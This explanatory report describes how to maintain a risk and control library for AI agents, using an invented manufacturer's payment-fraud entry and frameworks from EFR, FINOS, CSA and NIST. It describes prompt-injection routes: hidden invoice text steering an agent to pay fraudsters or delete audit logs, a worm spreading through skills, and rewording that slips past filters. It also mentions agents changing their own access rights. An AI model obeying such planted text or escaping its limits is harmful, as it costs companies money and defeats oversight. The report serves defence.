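A risk and control library needs separate fields for cause and consequence, as a list of attacks does. The cause can also determine which outside guidance applies. For example, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US agencies' October 2026 definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that result from prompt injection.

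One risk usually needs several controls, since each control works at one point and against some of the causes. Calling a supplier to confirm new bank details catches a false account number, but not an inflated delivery charge. Detective controls find the losses that preventive controls fail to stop.

Two controls may provide less protection together than they appear to. Suppose each misses 10% of fraudulent payments. If they fail independently, 1% of fraudulent payments get past both. But if the second control is a clerk who relies on the agent's summary, in the worst case both controls miss the same payments, and 10% get through. Each control's entry in the library should therefore record what the control relies on.

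A control can also address several risks. For example, the log of an agent's tool calls helps with payment fraud, data leaks and supplier disputes. If the company links one control entry to all three risks, it only has to update that entry when the log changes.

### From a new attack to a decision

When the security team confirms an attack, it can work through four steps:

1. **Describe the route.** Write down who supplies the harmful content, how it reaches the agent, what the agent does and what the company loses.
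2. **Find the existing risk.** Search the library for the loss, because the attack's name is unlikely to be there.
3. **Test the linked controls.** Check that each one applies to this route and works on the affected agent, then try a harmless version of the attack.
4. **Decide and record.** Amend an entry, add one, or record that no change is needed.

The third step often exposes the gap. The manufacturer's library may list the call to the supplier as a control on payment fraud, and clerks may make that call whenever they change a supplier record. But if the agent can take an account number straight from an invoice, the record doesn't change, so nobody makes the call.

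NIST (2026) proposes a similar method for adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. The method matches known attacks to controls, identifies the controls that organisations probably have already, and tailors controls to a particular use of AI. To identify existing controls, NIST has to assume that organisations have adopted its standard set for systems of moderate importance, and it has asked for comments on that assumption. A company can instead check which controls its own agents already have.

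| Finding | Decision | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The library has the loss, and the controls stop the attack | Record that no change is needed | A worm spreads through outside skills, but the company allows only skills from its internal store |
| The library has the loss, but the controls miss the attack | Amend the risk entry, and change or add a control | Hidden text in an invoice sends a payment to a fraudster |
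| The library doesn't have the loss | Add a risk entry and link controls to it | The company has to discard the agent's notes because it can't tell which are false |

A decision to change nothing still needs a record that includes the test result and the condition the decision depends on. If the manufacturer later lets finance staff install outside skills, someone can find the decision about the worm and reopen it. Without the record, another team may repeat the analysis when the same attack reappears under a new name.

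Amending an existing risk entry is usually better than adding a new one. A new entry makes sense when the loss is different or when a different person has to decide how much of it to accept. If only the cause is new, a separate entry splits one loss between two places, and its owner may see only part of it.

### Payment fraud before and after the agent

The following entry is an invented example for the manufacturer. The left-hand version dates from when clerks entered payments by hand, and the right-hand version covers an agent that releases routine payments by itself.

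| Field | Clerks enter payments | The agent releases routine payments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The company pays a fraudster instead of a supplier, or pays too much | Unchanged |
| Cause | A clerk believes a forged letter or email | The same forgery, or text in an email, invoice, tool description or saved note that steers the agent |
| Consequence | The company loses one or two payments and still owes the supplier | The company may lose hundreds of payments before anyone notices |
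| Preventive controls | A clerk calls the supplier, on the number already on file, before changing bank details | Staff still make the call. The payment tool looks up the account itself, and it refuses any invoice more than 2% above its order |
| Detective controls | A program compares payments with supplier records every evening | Every ten minutes, a program looks for payments to changed accounts with no recorded call, and suspends payments if it finds one. Repeated refusals by the payment tool trigger an alert |
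| Owner | Finance director | Finance director for the risk, head of payment systems for the tool |
| Test | An auditor reads a sample of call notes | Testers plant a false account in an invoice, send the tool a forbidden request and try to change an account through the supplier portal |
| Evidence | Call notes | Test results, with the date and the versions of the model, instructions and tool |
| Remaining risk | A clerk skips the call, or a fraudster deceives the clerk | A fraudster deceives the employee who calls, or suppliers overcharge by less than 2% |
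| Review trigger | Once a year | A change to the model, tools, memory or limits, a sharp rise in payments, a successful attack, or six months without a review |

The risk and its owner stay the same, and most of the work is in revising the controls. Because the payment tool looks up the account itself, a fraudster would now target the supplier records. Suppliers enter their own details through a web portal, so someone who breaks into a supplier's portal account could change the bank details and wait for the agent to pay. The call therefore has to happen before a change made through the portal takes effect.

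This also explains the change in the detective control. The old evening program compared each payment with the supplier record, so if a fraudster had altered the record, the payment still matched. The new program checks for evidence of the call, which the fraudster can't create by editing a supplier's details.

As with the poisoned skill, testers also have to bypass the model. They send a request containing an account number directly to the payment tool. If the tool accepts it, the control has failed, even if the agent behaved sensibly.

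The 2% tolerance exists because freight costs and exchange rates vary. If the agent makes 2,000 payments of $1,000 each day and every supplier overcharges by the full 2%, the company loses $40,000 a day. That much coordinated overcharging is unlikely, but the finance director now has a specific figure to accept or reject. She could also lower the tolerance and pay for clerks to handle more exceptions.

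### How European banks and insurers drafted their entries

*Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), published by the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), is one of the more concrete attempts to extend a risk library to agents. The EFR's cyber working group held workshops between late 2025 and early 2026 with security specialists from banks and insurers. According to the report, the participants first agreed on the scope and collected sources, then listed the risks. For each risk, they defined a control objective, meaning the result that its controls should achieve, and gave examples of controls that could achieve it.

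| Risk | Control objective, in short | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised tool use and privilege escalation | Give each agent the least access it needs | Code checks the amount and the beneficiary before a refund |
| Indirect prompt injection | Keep planted instructions from influencing plans or tool calls | A validator reviews the agent's plan before it acts |
| Weaknesses in suppliers and outside components | Manage outside models, tools and frameworks | An inventory lists every component and its version |
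| Loss of oversight and "drift" in autonomy | Keep people in charge of high-impact actions | The system pauses for approval of irreversible actions |
| Feedback loops through memory | Treat memory as a regulated input to decisions | Only trusted, signed sources can write to memory that decides cases |
| Market instability | Prevent agents from amplifying market swings | The system slows down or suspends trading by agents |

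EFR intends these risks to supplement the inventories that banks and insurers already have. It chose them because autonomy, tool use and memory either open new routes of attack or worsen familiar threats, but it doesn't label each risk as new or amplified. In its summary of key points, it calls the group a "distinct risk class", which could encourage a bank to copy all six into its library as new entries.

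Adding the six risks to a bank's library as new entries would create duplicates. In one of EFR's scenarios, an attacker manipulates a customer-service agent with a refund tool into making a large transfer to an outside account. The bank already has an entry for fraud, but if hidden text in an email caused the transfer, the same loss would also belong under unauthorised tool use and indirect prompt injection. It makes more sense for the bank to use the six risks as a checklist of causes, checking whether an agent could now cause each loss already in its library in one of these ways.

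The suggested controls vary in strength. For the refund tool, EFR proposes a policy engine, which is ordinary code that applies fixed rules. It would block any refund that changes the beneficiary's account number or exceeds an approved limit, regardless of how the attacker words the request. EFR warns against relying on the model's reasoning alone.

EFR's proposal for hidden instructions in an invoice is weaker. The hidden text tells a bank's agent to delete audit logs after processing the invoice. EFR would strip hidden text and anything that looks like an instruction, and have a validator reject any plan containing "delete logs". An attacker could get past the instruction filter by writing the instruction as an ordinary business request, as in EchoLeak, and past the validator by describing the deletion in other words. Giving the agent no permission to delete logs, which EFR recommends in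 its appendix, would be safer.

In that appendix, EFR makes its most useful recommendation for a library, which is that organisations name and ban the possible bypasses for each control objective. Its examples include agents that change their own access rights or reach sensitive data without going through a monitored interface. When writing the manufacturer's payment entry, an author who has to fill in a field for bypasses is more likely to think of the supplier portal, because the portal is a way around a control that otherwise works.

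EFR separates memory that records observations from memory that can be used to decide a case, so a note based on a supplier's email could never justify skipping a check.

EFR advises institutions to use models from several providers, in case an update makes one perform worse. This may help keep a service running, but it creates more work than it appears to. The same attack can succeed much more often against one model than another, so an institution has to repeat its attack tests on each model.

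EFR's examples don't name an owner for each control or define what would count as passing a test. EFR gives no likelihood ratings because it considers the technology too new to estimate them accurately. When the paper was published in June 2026, EFR was still asking its members for feedback before promoting the practices, and no institution had to adopt them. The paper is good evidence of what experienced security staff at banks and insurers consider sensible, but it contains no results from institutions that have used the controls.

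### FINOS, the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST

A company can borrow from three larger public collections instead of writing its library from scratch. FINOS starts from risks, the Cloud Security Alliance starts from controls, and NIST adapts a control catalogue that many organisations already use.

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) released version 3 of its catalogue, the *AI Governance Framework* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The framework gives each risk a number, a summary, a longer description and often examples from finance, and it links the catalogue to laws and standards. Its entry on model availability, RI-07, shows how a library can cover risks from agents without a new entry. RI-07 describes the risk that an AI service becomes too expensive or stops responding, and it lists agents that make too many requests as one possible cause, along with overlong prompts and badly written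 scripts.

The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including a control against prompt injection and one for testing the response to AI incidents (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The matrix is a spreadsheet that records each control's type and owner, the parts of the system and stages of the model's life it concerns, and the threats it addresses. A separate CSA bundle, *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025), covers how to apply and assess the controls.

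The ownership field is especially useful for agents. Bregkou lists five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, AI customer and cloud service provider. The manufacturer could use these roles to check whether it or a supplier has to inspect tool descriptions.

NIST's work on agents is the least advanced of the three. Its general catalogue, SP 800-53, contains controls for all kinds of computer systems. NIST says an overlay can adapt these controls to a particular situation by selecting from them, modifying them, adding guidance for a specific application, or setting values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for weaknesses.

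NIST has published an outline of one overlay, which covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures. A sample table in the outline lists 11 controls. NIST plans to add guidance to all 11 and recommend a setting for one, but not to reword any of their requirements. The sample is incomplete and doesn't cover agents, but it supports the view that companies can often extend existing controls before they write new ones.

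NIST plans to publish the agent overlay last and hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It had planned to release the first public drafts by the third quarter of its 2026 financial year (April to June). In late 2026, NIST's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems only as proposed uses, and its newest draft was the January outline. A company deploying an agent now can follow NIST's method, but there is no agent overlay for it to copy yet.

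### What a crosswalk shows

A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one framework or library to entries in another. It lets a company test a safeguard once and use the result to answer a customer who asks about OWASP, an auditor who asks about SP 800-53 and a regulator who asks about the EU AI Act.

A control in one library rarely matches exactly one control in another. In Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, the SP 800-53 control for managing accounts corresponds to 11 CSA entries. A company that has implemented one of those entries has covered part of the SP 800-53 control, but a spreadsheet that records only "linked" or "not linked" would show all of it as covered.

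CSA's own crosswalks are more informative because they separate full matches from partial ones. The table lists Bregkou's counts for the 247 controls in the matrix.

| Framework | Full match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 (German criteria for AI cloud services) | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management systems) | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 (certification for AI agents) | 70 | 73 | 104 |
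| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Fifty of CSA's controls have a full match in the EU AI Act, but that doesn't show what share of the Act a company would meet by adopting the matrix. Finding that share would mean starting from each duty in the Act and looking for controls that fulfil it, because a duty with no match in the matrix doesn't appear in these counts.

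CSA's ratings of how well the frameworks align need the same care. It rates both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 "high", although 59% of the controls have a full match in the ISO standard and only 28% do in AIUC-1. Bregkou explains that 97 of the 104 controls missing from AIUC-1 concern matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. That is a fair reason not to criticise AIUC-1 for omitting them, but a customer who sees an AIUC-1 certificate should still ask whether the supplier meets those other standards.

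Partial matches between controls can't be chained. If control A covers part of B, and B covers part of C, A and C may have nothing in common. A company that links its library to CSA's matrix and then uses CSA's crosswalk to claim compliance with the EU AI Act could be making this mistake.

A useful row in a crosswalk gives the version of each source, how the two entries relate and what remains uncovered. For example, the manufacturer could link its account lookup to SP 800-53's control on validating inputs and mark the link as partial, because the lookup restricts only one input to one tool.

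### Version history and retired entries

Counting the entries in an outside framework doesn't reveal everything that changed in an update. CSA's matrix grew from 243 control objectives to 247 in version 1.1, but Bregkou reports that CSA also refined the specifications of existing controls. A company that looked only for the four additional entries could miss a stricter version of a control it already uses. Open Security Architecture's crosswalk refers to version 1.0.3, so anyone who uses it with version 1.1 has to check the links first.

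On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its overlay project from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems", after an executive order required US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Documents it had already issued kept their old wording. A company that identifies its sources by title might now record the project as two, so library entries need permanent numbers.

Each change to the company's own library needs a date, a reason and the approver's name, and the earlier text has to remain available. If the manufacturer discovers a fraud from last March, the investigator needs to know which controls the company required at the time.

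A company can retire a risk entry when its systems can no longer cause the loss described, or when another entry has replaced it. A year without incidents is not enough, since the controls may have prevented them. The retired entry should keep its number and point to its replacement, if it has one. If the company reused the number for a new risk, old test reports would appear to refer to the new risk.

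Retiring a control is riskier because the control may protect against more than its name suggests. The manufacturer had a clerk release every payment, and it might retire that control once the payment tool can check accounts and orders itself. But the clerk may also have noticed when a supplier sent the same invoice twice. If the control's entry links to duplicate payments as well as fraud, its owner will see that the company still needs a way to catch duplicates. Otherwise, the company may not discover the gap until it has paid an invoice twice.

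### How a change reaches agents and suppliers

Amending a library entry does not protect anyone until someone changes the agents it applies to. The control's owner has to find those agents in the inventory, give each agent's owner a deadline and check the result. If 12 of the manufacturer's agents can request payments and nine have passed the new test, the library should show "nine out of 12", because "implemented" would hide the other three. Each exception needs a temporary restriction and an end date.

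The location of a control affects how quickly a change to it takes effect. If all 12 agents use one payment tool, a new limit in that tool applies to all of them at once. If the limit is in the agents' instructions instead, someone has to edit 12 sets of instructions, and each model may still fail to follow them. This is another reason to enforce important limits in shared tools.

Suppliers' controls are harder to change than a company's own. CSA provides a questionnaire with 320 questions that a company can use to assess itself or a supplier, but a written answer doesn't show that a control works. For important controls, the company can ask for test results and require the supplier by contract to notify it of changes. EFR recommends assessing suppliers even where their contracts don't mention agents, which is sensible because a supplier can add an agent to a product the company bought years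 ago.

Sometimes the supplier will refuse. For example, the operator of the tax-number lookup may not want to warn one small customer before editing a tool description. The manufacturer can then itself compare each description with the approved text, and record that it no longer relies on the supplier for this control.

FINOS warns in RI-05, its entry on model versions, that a provider may update a model or its hidden instructions without telling customers. An organisation that starts a review only when the provider announces a change will miss these updates, so a failed regression test should also trigger a review.

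### Does a mapped control stop the attack?

Critics of these libraries argue that they create an appearance of coverage. A company can fill in every row of a crosswalk, report full coverage to its board and still lose money to one email. Truong-Le and colleagues found that researchers have not directly tested most of the published links between safeguards and attacks on agents, which gives this criticism some weight. NIST itself wrote in its concept paper, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, that the overlays "will not be a comprehensive set of controls for securing an enterprise".

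Coverage of the manufacturer's payment entry can vary widely depending on how it is measured. The entry has five controls: the call, the account lookup, the order check, the search for changed accounts with no recorded call, and the alert on repeated refusals. If all five match an entry in a public framework, four are running, and two have stopped an attack in a test, the company could accurately report 100%, 80% or 40% coverage. The finance director would need the 40% figure to know how many controls have been shown to work.

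Mapping still has a use that testing can't easily replace. Comparing a control library with the CSA matrix can reveal in an afternoon, without attacking anything, that a team has no control for outside tools or for responding to AI incidents. The criticism therefore applies mainly to companies that report mapping as protection, and much less to those that use it to decide what to test.

One reply to the critics is that every control should have evidence from an attack test. This works well for controls meant to stop or detect an attack, but the kind of test has to suit the control.

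| Kind of control | Useful evidence | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A limit in ordinary code | Reading the code and sending a forbidden request directly | Routes around the tool |
| A model or detector that recognises attacks | Many attempts by testers who adapt to it | Attackers with more time or better methods |
| Human approval | A realistic but harmless fraudulent request during a normal working day | Busier days and less experienced staff |
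| An alert | The time from a planted event to an effective response | Events that don't trigger the alert |
| An owner or a contract term | A drill in which someone has to use the authority | Whether the person will act in a real emergency |

Some controls, such as record-keeping rules, can't usefully be tested by attacking them, although an investigator can try to reconstruct an old payment from the records. Testing every control on every agent would also be expensive. A company with 247 controls and 12 agents would have 2,964 combinations to test, and most would have little to do with its largest losses. The company could reasonably start with the few controls it relies on to prevent those losses.

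Testing controls one at a time can miss an attack that bypasses them. A payment tool might reject every false account number, and employees might phone to confirm every change they know about, but an attacker could still alter the supplier's records through the supplier portal without triggering either check. At least one test should therefore follow the whole route, from the attacker's first message or portal login to the money leaving the account.

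CSA seems to recognise that its matrix needs stronger evidence. It offers a public registry for self-assessments and certification based on an outside audit. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that CSA is planning an annex to the matrix. CSA intended to develop validation protocols for the annex between October and December 2026 and run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027. Until results appear, a company can't assume that a certified supplier's agent has resisted an attack.

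Test evidence also goes out of date. If the manufacturer replaces its agent's model, the old results no longer apply to any control that relies on the model to recognise a planted instruction. The library should list that control as untested until someone repeats the test. The results for the account lookup still apply, because the lookup doesn't depend on the model.
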